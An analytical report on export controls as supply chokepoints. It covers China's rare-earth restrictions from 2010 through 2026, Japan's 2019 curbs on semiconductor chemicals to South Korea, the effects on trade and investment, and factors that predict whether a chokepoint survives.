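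In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, which is fighting Myanmar's military government, captured important rare earth mines near the Chinese border. It imposed a 20 percent levy on exports, and China closed border crossings. Sanderson reports that shipments fell to just over 300 tonnes in March 2025, 89 percent less than a year earlier. They recovered quickly in April as the two sides negotiated, and in October China agreed to reopen the crossings to normal trade. China's imports of rare earths from all countries were about 101,000 tonnes in 2025, down 24 percent, partly because Mountain Pass had also stopped selling to China.

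Sanderson argues that this shortage may help explain why China restricted exports of heavy rare earths in April 2025, a month after the low point. On this view, China was keeping scarce material for its own factories as well as putting pressure on other countries. The timing fits, but the restrictions also came during a trade war with the United States, and China could have had both motives.

The Kachin forces can disrupt China's supply of heavy rare earths, but they have almost nowhere else to sell, because the mines lie beside the Chinese border and few plants outside China can separate these elements. In a long stoppage, they would lose their income while Chinese magnet makers drew on stocks and used less dysprosium. Grain boundary diffusion already reduces how much dysprosium magnets need, though magnets for the hottest motors may always need some.

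## Rare-earth export controls and the building of supply outside China

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later, Japanese companies found that their rare-earth shipments were no longer leaving Chinese ports. Many governments noticed for the first time how much they depended on China for these metals, but most soon lost interest. Since April 2025 China has restricted exports more openly and for much longer than it did in 2010.

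### Was there an embargo in 2010?

Global Trade Alert, a database of trade restrictions, dates the stoppage of Chinese rare-earth exports to Japan from 21 September to 20 November 2010. China never admitted to it, and a trade official quoted in Reuters' *China denies rare earth ban on Japan* (2010) said the country had issued no measures to restrict exports to Japan. Japanese companies blamed the stoppage on extra paperwork and inspections at Chinese ports, according to antidumping.vn's *Japanese minister says China rare earth de facto export ban persists* (2010).

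East Asia Forum's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013) questioned the common view that China had used rare earths to punish Japan. China had cut its export quotas by 40 percent in 2010, so some exporters may have been running out of quota. Shipments to the United States and Europe also resumed in November, according to Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010), so the delays had not affected Japan alone. But Global Trade Alert records that all exporters stopped shipping to Japan on the same day, and exporters running out of quota would have stopped at different times. An unwritten instruction to exporters or customs officers seems the most likely explanation.

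Japan released the captain on 24 September, three days after the stoppage began and before many factories could have run short. Fear of a shortage may have contributed to the decision. But shipments did not resume for weeks, which is odd if China had stopped them only to get the captain back.

### The price spike and Japan's response

Prices kept rising after the shipments resumed, because the quotas remained. Dysprosium oxide cost 91 dollars a kilogram in January 2009 and 2,377 dollars in August 2011, according to Sanderson. Even the price of cerium, which mines produce in surplus, rose from about 4 dollars to 150, according to Human Progress. China set its quotas by weight, so a tonne of cerium used up as much quota as a tonne of dysprosium.

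In March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about China's export quotas and duties. A WTO panel ruled against China, the appeal judges upheld the ruling in August 2014, and China dropped the quotas at the start of 2015. The ruling did not cover the stoppage of shipments to Japan, which was not based on a published rule that anyone could challenge. Beattie (2015), in *Rare earths and China’s self-correcting folly*, gives the market as much credit as the WTO for defeating the quotas. Chinese companies helped by evading them with tricks they had learned to get around other countries' trade barriers.

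Japan's government worked with industry to reduce the use of rare earths, and the IEA reports that total demand fell to 30 percent below its 2010 level. Imports fell even faster at first, from 28,500 tonnes in 2010 to 6,100 in the first half of 2012, an annual rate 57 percent lower (Seaman 2012). Seaman attributes much of this drop to a stagnant economy and the 2011 earthquake, so the policy accounts for only part of it.

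Japan also paid for a new supplier. In 2011 JOGMEC, the state agency that secures the country's mineral supplies, and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, which mines rare earths in Australia and separates them in Malaysia. When the island dispute flared up again in 2012, China did not stop shipments. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* suggests that an embargo had become riskier for China and would have hurt Japan much less.

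### April 2025: licences for seven elements

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covers compounds, alloys and magnets that contain them. It does not cover neodymium or praseodymium, the main magnet metals.

This time China acted openly and under its own law. A 2020 statute and regulations from December 2024 allow it to restrict "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Sanderson concludes that the tariffs gave China a chance to use a system it had already built.

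The first licences took weeks to arrive. China exported no dysprosium oxide in May. Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, and carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut output or stopped production lines. One industry executive told Sanderson that a ship carrying magnets to General Motors had turned back mid-voyage. General Motors had signed a long-term contract with a magnet maker outside China in 2023, but the contract did not protect it in time.

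By July, magnet exports to the United States had returned to their 2024 average. China exported more magnets in 2025 than in 2024, and its total rare-earth exports rose 12.9 percent to a record 62,585 tonnes. But exports of the seven controlled elements fell. China was therefore selling plenty of finished magnets while foreign magnet makers struggled to get the heavy rare earths they needed to make their own.

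The licences also give China information, because applicants have to explain who will use the material and for what. German carmakers had to promise, for each batch of magnets, that none would go to military users. Sanderson points out that Western companies often cannot trace their own supply chains this far. Farrell and Newman described how states can monitor the traffic through a financial hub, and the licences let China monitor the magnet trade in a similar way.

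### October 2025: foreign-made goods

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They added five elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) and covered equipment and technology for every stage from mining to recycling. China also claimed authority over trade between other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of their value, or if the goods were made with Chinese rare-earth technology.

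The IEA describes this rule as covering parts, components and assemblies. On that reading, a Vietnamese factory selling a $200 motor to Germany would need China's permission if the motor contained more than 20 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths. Chinese lawyers called the rule their country's version of "long-arm jurisdiction". The United States had already used the same approach to control Dutch lithography machines that contained American parts. China could not inspect factories in Vietnam, but it could refuse to supply any company it caught breaking the rule.

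The IEA estimates that full enforcement of these controls by China would put 6.5 trillion dollars of annual production in other countries at risk, almost half of it in the car industry. This is the value of all the goods that depend on rare earths, so the loss would be that large only if their production stopped for a year. The disruption in April and May 2025 was far smaller. The IEA also calculates that countries outside China could hold in stock a year's worth of the magnet materials they import from China at a net operating cost of about 200 million dollars. Such a stock could prevent most of the loss from a short cut-off, but the countries would need licences from China to fill it with heavy rare earths.

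Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China then suspended the October controls, most of which had not yet taken effect, until 10 November 2026.

### The measures against Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces might respond if China attacked Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to anyone whose use of the goods could strengthen it. Chavez (2026), in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, notes that China did not specify which goods the ban covered, so suppliers had to guess. In February China named 20 Japanese companies and institutions that could receive no dual-use goods, and put another 20 on a watch list. In June it barred 20 more from receiving them.

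In practice the restrictions affected civilian industry too. According to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026), Chinese customs data show no exports of dysprosium or terbium to Japan after October 2025, so these exports had stopped well before the January announcement. Light rare earths kept arriving with little disruption. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026) cites Japanese figures showing that dysprosium imports from all countries fell to 13 tonnes in the first half of 2026 and yttrium imports fell by 74 percent. The figures list no dysprosium from China in four of the six months, which implies that a little arrived in the other two.

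In July, China's rare-earth magnet exports to Japan also fell 52.2 percent from a year earlier, to 111 tonnes, while its magnet exports worldwide fell only 3.6 percent, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that China detained two employees of the Japanese company Fuji Electric in May, accusing them of trying to take rare-earth products out of the country.

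Japanese companies have been drawing on stocks and recycling more. In October, Japanese officials and trading executives warned that an yttrium shortage could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). The Straits Times calls the measures less severe than those of 2010, but they have lasted much longer and focus on the elements Japan finds hardest to buy elsewhere.

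### The truce and the controls outside it

On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists the six suspended notices, which also cover some superhard materials and battery products. The truce never covered the licences for the original seven elements, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms that exporters still need them.

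| Announced | What China restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Exports of rare-earth processing technology | In force |
| December 2024 | Dual-use goods for the American military | In force |
| April 2025 | Seven elements and magnets containing them, by licence | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more elements, equipment, foreign-made goods | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
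| January 2026 | Dual-use goods for Japan's military and for uses that could strengthen it | In force |

### What China obtained

The best evidence that the controls worked is the Busan agreement. It capped the tariffs Trump had imposed on Chinese goods in his second term at about 20 percent, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). They had peaked at 145 percent in April 2025. The United States also suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China had announced its October controls ten days after that rule took effect. Earlier in 2025, the United States had let jet-engine sales resume after China eased rare-earth exports. Sanderson thinks the controls probably influenced Trump's decision to lower tariffs.

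The influence of the export controls is hard to separate from other pressures. High tariffs were also raising costs for American importers, and China made concessions too, including large purchases of soybeans. Trump had answered the October controls by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff, so part of the deal was only that he dropped a threat the controls had provoked.

China has not obtained a lasting settlement either. The two governments have discussed $60 billion of further tariff cuts but have not agreed on them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the United States imposed new restrictions on AI chips in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that a summit in Shenzhen that month produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. American officials complain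 that their companies still cannot get enough rare earths, so China has kept much of its leverage during the truce.

Japan has conceded less. By June 2026 Takaichi had refused to retract her remarks about Taiwan, although Japanese companies were calling for talks. Giving way on Taiwan would have damaged Japan's security policy and its alliance with the United States, whereas a government can easily lower a tariff and raise it again. The restrictions may still discourage other governments from making similar statements, but nobody can measure how often this happens.

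### New refineries and who pays for them

Lynas began separating heavy rare earths in Malaysia in 2025 and plans to process 5,000 tonnes of heavy feedstock a year there. JOGMEC helped finance the expansion in 2023, two years before China introduced its export licences. In 2026 Lynas agreed to sell Japan up to 75 percent of its heavy oxides. JOGMEC and the Japanese company Iwatani are also investing up to 110 million euros in Caremag, a French refinery, and Solvay is expanding its plant at La Rochelle. Australia has lent 1.725 billion Australian dollars for the Eneabba refinery, which will be the country's first to produce separated oxides, according to Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms*.

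The United States has committed almost 3 billion dollars to rare-earth companies in 2025 and 2026, through loans, grants and share purchases. The Defense Department invested in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, and guaranteed it for ten years a price of at least 110 dollars a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium. If the market price is lower, the government pays the difference. Lynas's latest contract with Japan also sets a minimum price of 110 dollars.

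Such guarantees address the risk that Chinese quotas will push prices down. The refinery in the earlier example would need forty years to recover its investment at 60 dollars a kilogram, but less than four at a guaranteed 110 dollars. If the market price stayed at 60 dollars, the guarantee would cost the government 50 dollars a kilogram, or 250 million dollars a year for the refinery's 5,000 tonnes. The market price used for MP Materials' guarantee comes from Asian Metal, a company in Beijing, because so few rare earths are traded outside China. China's quotas therefore affect how much the American government has to pay.

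Heavy rare earths currently attract investors even without a guarantee. China's export licences have split the market, and BOFIT cites an IEA finding that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. A refinery that would lose money at Chinese prices can make a large profit at European ones. But China could close most of this gap within months by granting more licences, so a bank would be unwise to count on the gap lasting for the life of a loan.

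The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China will take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, nearly half of it for refining and a third for magnets. By 2035, it expects existing sites and their planned expansions to cover about half of that demand in mining, a quarter in refining and well under a fifth in magnets. The IEA press release *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026) gives the same shares for "existing and announced" capacity, but the report itself counts new projects separately and says they could narrow the gap but not close it.

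### Why magnets lag behind mines

Existing and announced mines outside China could produce more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035. Refineries outside China could process less than 40,000 tonnes, and planned metal, alloy and magnet plants could use only about 18,000. Unless more magnet plants open, much of the new material will have to go to China.

A rare-earth mine can open before anyone nearby can use its product, because it can export its concentrate, as Mountain Pass did to China for years. A magnet plant needs customers around the time it opens. Those customers want proof that it can meet their specifications before they sign a long contract, but without such a contract the plant may be unable to borrow the money to build. Magnet makers also need equipment and experience that are scarce outside China, while rare-earth miners can use much of the same machinery as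 other miners.

China's export rules make the problem worse. Foreign magnet makers pay high prices for heavy rare earths and then compete with Chinese magnets made from cheap ones. Suppose a kilogram of magnet contains 20 grams of dysprosium, which costs $250 a kilogram in China and $1,250 in Europe. The dysprosium would add $5 to the cost of the Chinese magnet and $25 to the European one. If the Chinese magnet sold for $60, the extra $20 would be a serious handicap, even before counting Chinese makers' tax advantage. The licences can therefore hurt companies trying to replace Chinese magnets more than companies that buy them.

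Even so, the United States could have plants capable of making up to 50,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2030, compared with none before 2025, according to an expert cited by Sanderson. One of them, owned by the German company Vacuumschmelze, opened in South Carolina in 2025. Magnets are roughly 30 percent rare earth by weight, so making 50,000 tonnes would take about 15,000 tonnes of rare earths. That would be most of the 18,000 tonnes in the IEA's figure, which also covers Europe, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The IEA probably assumes that some of the American projects will never be finished.

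The plants will also need buyers. The United States imports only about 3,000 tonnes of magnets a year, though many more arrive inside finished motors and other goods. Unless companies make more of those goods in the United States, the new plants will have to export magnets at prices that compete with China's.

### 2010 and 2025 compared

The first crisis ended too soon for most new producers. Prices collapsed from 2011 as buyers used less and supply increased. Molycorp, the American company that had reopened Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas survived with help from Japanese lenders, but for years it separated only light rare earths. According to *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*, Japan's dependence on China fell but later rose again to about 70 percent because demand grew faster than the new supply. Missile manufacturers may pay extra for a safer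 source, but consumer goods companies usually will not.

The second crisis has already lasted longer than the first. The licences have no end date, and MP Materials has a ten-year price guarantee, so it should survive a price fall like the one that ruined Molycorp. China's share of refining has also started to fall. In June 2026 the G7 set a target of relying on no single country outside the group for more than 60 percent of rare earths and magnets by 2030. That may be possible for light rare earths, but it looks out of reach for sintered magnets because China still makes nearly all of them.

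China has also learned from 2010. It restricts processing technology and can now single out individual companies. In June it put MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, another company trying to build an American supply chain, on its export control list. Meanwhile, it lets most foreign manufacturers buy finished magnets, so few have an urgent reason to pay more for another source.

The new investment will probably create more lasting capacity than the first wave did, because governments have promised to cover losses that private investors could not bear after 2011. BOFIT cites a warning from Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, that this could make rare earths from outside China permanently more expensive, even without a shortage. Taxpayers or customers would have to keep paying the difference in years when Chinese supplies were cheap and plentiful. Few governments apart from Japan's were willing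 to do that after 2010.

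## Semiconductor chemicals: Japan's 2019 restrictions on South Korea

Japan had been the target when China held back rare earths in 2010. In July 2019, during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, which are used to make chips and phone screens. Over the next eighteen months, Korean companies bought about an eighth as much hydrogen fluoride from Japan as before, but slightly more photoresist.

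### What the three chemicals do

Hydrogen fluoride dissolves silicon dioxide, the insulating layer on a wafer, but barely attacks the silicon underneath. Chipmakers use it to etch patterns and clean wafers, either as a gas or dissolved in water. Traces of metal in it can stay on the wafer and make transistors leak current. Suppliers express purity as a number of nines, so 5N means 99.999 percent. A kilogram of 5N material contains 10 milligrams of impurities, while a kilogram of 12N material contains a billionth of a gram. Ordinary hydrogen fluoride is an old bulk chemical, but it is hard to purify and then keep clean, because every tank, valve and pipe can contaminate it again.

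Each type of photoresist suits a particular wavelength of light, and Japan's controls covered mainly the resist for EUV lithography machines. That resist costs $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, whereas Korea's photoresist imports from Japan averaged about $150 a kilogram in 2018. Fluorinated polyimide is a plastic that protects the OLED screens of phones, so it matters more to display makers than to chipmakers.

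### Why chipmakers rarely change suppliers

Before using a new supplier's acid or resist, a chipmaker has to test it on wafers to check that yields do not fall. Mizuho Bank's *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響* (2023), an analysis of the Japanese restrictions, explains that these tests require stopping a working production line, and that the industry avoids changing any material once it is part of a manufacturing recipe.

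Switching to a cheaper supplier would also save little. Chips made up a fifth of South Korea's exports, but the country imported only about $73 million worth of Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018. A supplier charging 10 percent less would have saved it about $7 million a year, and one contaminated batch could easily cost a chipmaker more than that.

Mizuho Bank thinks Samsung and its Korean competitor SK Hynix had known about the risk at least since the 2011 earthquake disrupted Japanese supplies. The two companies encouraged other suppliers but had little reason to test those suppliers' products on working lines. They also asked Japanese suppliers to produce in Korea, but the suppliers were reluctant because they feared their technology would leak.

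### Individual licences instead of a ban

Japanese exporters could previously get a bulk licence, normally valid for three years, that covered many shipments. On 1 July 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that from 4 July bulk licences would no longer cover the three chemicals or the technology to make them. Exporters would need a separate licence for each contract and have to report the buyer, the specifications and other details. In August, Japan also removed South Korea from its list of countries with simplified export procedures.

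METI said that trust between the two countries had been badly damaged and that there had been unspecified "inappropriate" cases involving exports to Korea. Korea called the measure retaliation for a 2018 ruling in which its Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during Japan's colonial rule. Japan maintains that a 1965 treaty settled all such claims. METI's notice does not mention the ruling, but the ruling was the main reason for the loss of trust METI cited.

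CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, insisted in *Misconceptions Regarding the Implementation of Export Controls* (2019) that it was wrong to call the measure an embargo. The rule did not ban exports, but exporters could not count on a licence. The Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains* describes the measure as tighter procedures combined with the threat of a ban.

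A licence took around 90 days to obtain, according to Deccan Herald's *Japan expresses regret over WTO panel on trade dispute with South Korea*. If a factory had 60 days of stock and its supplier applied on the first day, the factory would run short for 30 days. After that, the supplier could maintain deliveries by applying every month, if METI approved the applications. The delay alone would therefore cause only one shortage, but factories would have reason to fear a refusal for as long as the rule was in force.

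For high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, the delay was much longer. The Japanese company Morita Chemical shipped some to Korea on 8 January 2020, two weeks after METI's approval. Kwon reports in *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?* that this was only the second approval for the product since July. Kim (2024) writes in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* that Japan never applied any restrictions in practice. That may be true of outright bans, but two approvals in six months must have felt much like a ban to the buyers.

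Japan eased the rules for photoresist on 20 December 2019 by allowing three-year bulk licences for some sales. It did not ease them for the other two chemicals until March 2023, when the two countries' leaders agreed to restore normal trade. METI brought back bulk licences for all three on 23 March, and Korea dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Japan restored Korea to its list of preferred countries on 21 July, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023).

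Earlier in March 2023, the Korean government had proposed compensating the victims through a Korean foundation. The proposal, which Japan could regard as a concession, came almost four years after the restrictions began. By then, Korean companies had long since adapted, and South Korea had a new president who wanted better relations with Japan.

### Measuring the fall in trade

A simple comparison of trade before and after July 2019 could mislead, because demand for memory chips fell that year and the pandemic followed. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the restricted trade with changes in similar trade that the policy did not target. They took monthly Japanese and Korean customs data from January 2018 to May 2021. Their comparison covered related chemicals as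 well as exports of the same chemicals to other countries. In simplified form, it estimates what would have happened without the policy:

**expected change = other chemicals to Korea × hydrogen fluoride elsewhere ÷ other chemicals elsewhere**

Suppose Japan's exports of other chemicals to Korea fell to 90 percent of their earlier level, its hydrogen fluoride exports to other countries rose to 110 percent, and its exports of other chemicals to other countries did not change. Without the restrictions, hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea should then have been at 0.90 × 1.10 ÷ 1.00, or 99 percent of their earlier level. If they were at 5 percent, the restrictions reduced them by about 95 percent from that expected level.

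The estimated fall in hydrogen fluoride exports in the third quarter of 2019 was 96.8 percent. Makioka and Zhang found no comparable fall for photoresist or polyimide. Because the policy affected only one country and a few products, ordinary significance tests can make chance results look significant. Makioka and Zhang therefore repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time as if the policy had targeted some other product or country. The fall in hydrogen fluoride exports was well outside the usual range of the results.

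They also used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other trade flows that had moved like the restricted flow before July 2019. For Korean imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, the mix gave a weight of 38 percent to hydrogen fluoride from China, 38 percent to a group of related chemicals from Japan, and smaller weights to other flows. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride dropped far below the mix after July.

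Both comparisons are imperfect because the policy probably affected some of the trade used as a baseline. Japanese companies sold more hydrogen fluoride to the United States after the restrictions, for example, and Korean buyers could turn to China. Both effects would exaggerate the estimated fall, but they are too small to explain a fall of this size.

An earlier version of the study, from 2023, gives an average fall of 87.9 percent from July 2019 to May 2021, while the 96.8 percent covers only the first quarter after the announcement. The two versions also use different starting periods and comparison products. The coefficients in the 2023 version imply that trade recovered a little after the first shock and then stayed low, with falls of about 92 percent in the second half of 2019, 83 percent in 2020 and 85 percent in early 2021.

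Makioka and Zhang also estimate that Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 percent in the third quarter of 2019, and suggest that chipmakers postponed buying machines because they lacked chemicals. This is less convincing, because a few very expensive machines make up most of that trade, so it varies greatly between quarters, and memory-chip makers had a separate reason to postpone investment. Japan also pointed out in 2020 that the Korean government had repeatedly reported no disruption to production, according to Asia Economy's *Japan "WTO Export Restriction Panel Established, Deeply Disappointed"*.

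### What the customs codes hide

South Korea's overall import figures for 2018 are a poor guide to which chemical was most vulnerable. Japan supplied 88 percent of South Korea's imported photoresist, 32 percent of its hydrogen fluoride and 21 percent of the category that includes fluorinated polyimide. China supplied 63 percent of the hydrogen fluoride, but the customs code covers every purity, and a chipmaker that needed 12N acid (99.9999999999 percent pure) could not replace it with the average Chinese product. Average prices don't reflect Japanese companies' reputation for the purest grades, since Japanese hydrogen fluoride cost 1.77 dollars a kilogram and Chinese 1.86.

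The photoresist code is even less helpful because EUV resist made up less than 1 percent of the category by weight. If Japan had stopped exporting it completely, the category's export value would have fallen by a larger percentage because EUV resist is so expensive, but ordinary monthly variation could still have hidden the drop. The finding that total photoresist exports did not fall therefore does not show that Japan kept exporting EUV resist.

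Kim uses more detailed Korean codes for photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. For polyimide, Kim uses a code that customs authorities reserve for acrylic plastics, so those figures are probably a poor guide to polyimide. The table gives Kim's results but leaves Belgium out of the photoresist shares because resist from there may have been Japanese.

| Product | Japan's share of Korean imports, January 2018 to June 2019 | Japan's share, July 2019 to December 2020 | Monthly value of imports from Japan (earlier period = 100) |
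|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.6% | 93.8% | 110 |
| Fluorinated polyimide (doubtful code) | 44.6% | 39.9% | 83 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 10.9% | 12 |

### Hydrogen fluoride: Korean companies take over

These figures imply that Korea's total hydrogen fluoride imports fell by about half. Japan supplied 42.8 percent of the total before the restrictions. Imports from Japan then fell to 12 percent of their earlier value, or 5.1 percent of the old total. If that was 10.9 percent of the new total, the new total was only 47 percent of the old one. Korean factories kept making chips, so domestic producers must have supplied much of the difference. Makioka and Zhang used the broader code and found little change in total imports, perhaps because that code includes large quantities of cheaper grades.

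In January 2020, six months after Japan's announcement, the Korean government reported that the chemical company Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride at 12N purity. Its Japanese competitor Stella Chemifa advertises 12N or better. Korea's SK Materials began mass-producing hydrogen fluoride gas at 5N purity in June, and by September Samsung was using domestic hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

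Six months is too short to develop such a process from nothing. Soulbrain probably had most of the necessary skill already but lacked a customer willing to test the product, and the restrictions made customers willing. Because hydrogen fluoride is an ingredient of chemical weapons, Japan also examined exports of it especially strictly, which gave Korean buyers another reason to switch.

### Photoresist: a Japanese product by way of Belgium

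Korean companies could not replace EUV resist that quickly, so they stockpiled. Imports of photoresist from Japan almost doubled in July 2019. Two months later, imports had fallen by about two-thirds, and they stayed low for six months before rising again.

Kim built a model in which a company that fears a cut-off can either stockpile Japanese material or buy from another country. The company stockpiles when Japan supplies almost everything, because there are few other sources, and switches when Japan supplies less than half. The model reproduces the different responses for photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, but this is partly because Kim used data from after July 2019 to estimate how likely companies thought a refusal was. That estimate peaks at 45 percent in August 2019. The model also leaves out Korean producers, who were an important part of the response for hydrogen fluoride.

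Belgium became a second source of EUV resist. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the third quarter of 2019, mostly because the price per kilogram increased. In 2018 Korea had imported about 700 tonnes of Belgian resist at 5.52 dollars a kilogram, worth 3.9 million dollars. One tonne of EUV resist at 4,000 dollars a kilogram would have more than doubled that value while adding hardly any weight.

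Makioka and Zhang call Samsung's purchase of six to ten months' worth of resist from a Belgian supplier a successful move away from Japan. But they identify the supplier as RMQC, a joint venture between the Japanese chemical company JSR and the Belgian research centre imec, and Kim describes it as JSR's own company. On either account, Samsung was still buying from a business at least partly owned by a Japanese company. Japan's resist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, so some of the resist may have gone from Japan to Korea through Belgium. Kim concludes that Korea did not really replace Japanese resist, and the supplier's ownership supports that view.

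Japan's licence rule, unlike the American and Chinese rules on foreign-made goods, applied only to goods and technology leaving Japan for Korea. A Japanese-owned factory in Belgium could therefore sell to Samsung without a licence. Japan either did not want to stop the Belgian sales or had no rule to stop them.

### More factories, but no more research

In August 2019 the Korean government named 100 strategic products, including the three restricted chemicals, and promised to invest 7.8 trillion won (about 6 billion dollars) over seven years in making them in Korea. It also increased its research budget, and in July 2020 it extended the list to 338 products. Many accounts therefore describe the dispute as the start of a national research drive.

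Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) tested this in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, using data on Korean listed companies. Companies capable of making the restricted materials added tangible assets such as plant and equipment, and their sales grew, but they did not increase their research spending. The subsidies did not increase research either, though the companies' profits improved. This fits Soulbrain's quick success, since a company that already knows how to make a product needs to expand production more than research.

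A lack of orders seems to have mattered more than a lack of knowledge for the companies best placed to replace Japanese supplies. The result provides little evidence about government laboratories, unlisted companies, or companies that could not yet make the materials and had the most to learn, so it does not rule out a research drive among them.

Makioka and Zhang found a similar pattern in company accounts. Average sales of four Korean chemical companies were 39 percent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and the companies greatly increased their investment in 2020. Sales of the Korean subsidiaries of four Japanese companies rose 56 percent between the same periods. These figures have no comparison group, and the Korean companies were already growing before the dispute.

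### Damage to Japan and Korea's remaining dependence

In August 2019, suppliers and experts warned in the Taipei Times that the restrictions could erode Japan's dominance. They were right about hydrogen fluoride. Korea's monthly hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell from 5.29 million dollars in June 2019 to 0.68 million in May 2020, according to Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*. At that rate, Japanese exporters were losing about 55 million dollars in sales a year. Mizuho Bank did not expect the trade to recover after 2023, because Korean chipmakers had tested the domestic product and had no reason to change back. This reluctance to switch now protects Korean suppliers, as it protected Japanese suppliers before 2019.

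The wider damage to Japan is less clear. The combined sales of the four Japanese parent companies fell by about 15 percent from 2018 to 2021, but some of them make many other products, and the pandemic also affected those years. The 2023 version of Makioka and Zhang's study found no fall in Japan's total production of hydrofluoric acid. Japan's photoresist sales to Korea grew from about 400 million dollars in 2018, when they were more than five times its hydrogen fluoride sales there.

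Korea's dependence on Japanese photoresist has lasted. Japan's share was still almost 94 percent in the eighteen months to December 2020, and Mizuho Bank reports that Japanese companies still monopolised the world market for EUV resist in 2021. The American company DuPont announced plans in January 2020 to develop and make EUV resist in Korea, but this had not changed the market by 2021. Later evidence is less precise. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) still found important gaps, and Hayakawa (2026), in *日韓経済協力の新たな方向性*, describes Japanese materials and Korean chipmaking as closely linked.

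Japanese suppliers now make more of their chemicals in Korea. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, one of the main resist makers, began producing EUV resist there in 2021. In September 2026 it completed another materials plant in Pyeongtaek for 101 billion won (73 million dollars), according to *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea* (Cheng, 2026). Korean chipmakers still depend on the company's know-how, but Japan can no longer block deliveries of resist made in Korea by withholding export licences. It could still restrict the ingredients or the technology, but that would probably take longer to hurt Korean chipmakers.

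Plants in Korea do not protect chipmakers from shortages further up the supply chain. The Korea Times (2026) reported in January that Korea was again trying to reduce its dependence on Japanese materials, this time because China's new restrictions on dual-use exports to Japan threatened Japanese suppliers and therefore their Korean customers.

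## What predicts whether a chokepoint survives a determined rival

Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride and photoresist on the same day. Korean companies soon made much of the hydrogen fluoride themselves but kept buying Japanese resist. China has made similarly uneven progress with engines and lithography machines. It has replaced Russian engines in most of its new fighters but still puts Western engines in its airliners. It has started producing immersion DUV machines but has made no chips with an EUV machine of its own. These comparisons help test explanations because the buyer's country and the period are nearly the same within each pair.

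### Nine candidate factors

The five technologies suggest nine factors that might keep a chokepoint in place. A factor is useful for prediction only if some finding could refute it, so the table gives such a finding for each factor.

| Factor | A chokepoint should last longer if | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before errors show | Makers learn of mistakes only after months or years | Rivals master such products as quickly as ones that fail at once |
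| Hard parts that must work together | The product has many of them | Rivals copy complex machines as quickly as single materials |
| Speed of the leader | The leader keeps improving the product | Rivals catch fast-moving leaders as often as slow ones |
| Market size | World demand fills only one or two efficient plants | Small markets attract as many unsubsidised newcomers as large ones |
| Qualification and service records | Buyers require long tests or years of use | Buyers accept new suppliers just as quickly where they require such proof |
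| Good-enough substitute | Buyers cannot use a worse product | Rivals take just as long where a worse product would do |
| Unity among suppliers | All capable suppliers refuse together | Buyers fare no better when some suppliers keep selling |
| Leakage | Staff and used machines stay out of the rival's reach | Rivals that obtain them progress no faster |
| The rival's money and home market | The rival cannot fund losses or reserve customers for its own firms | Subsidised and protected firms catch up no faster |

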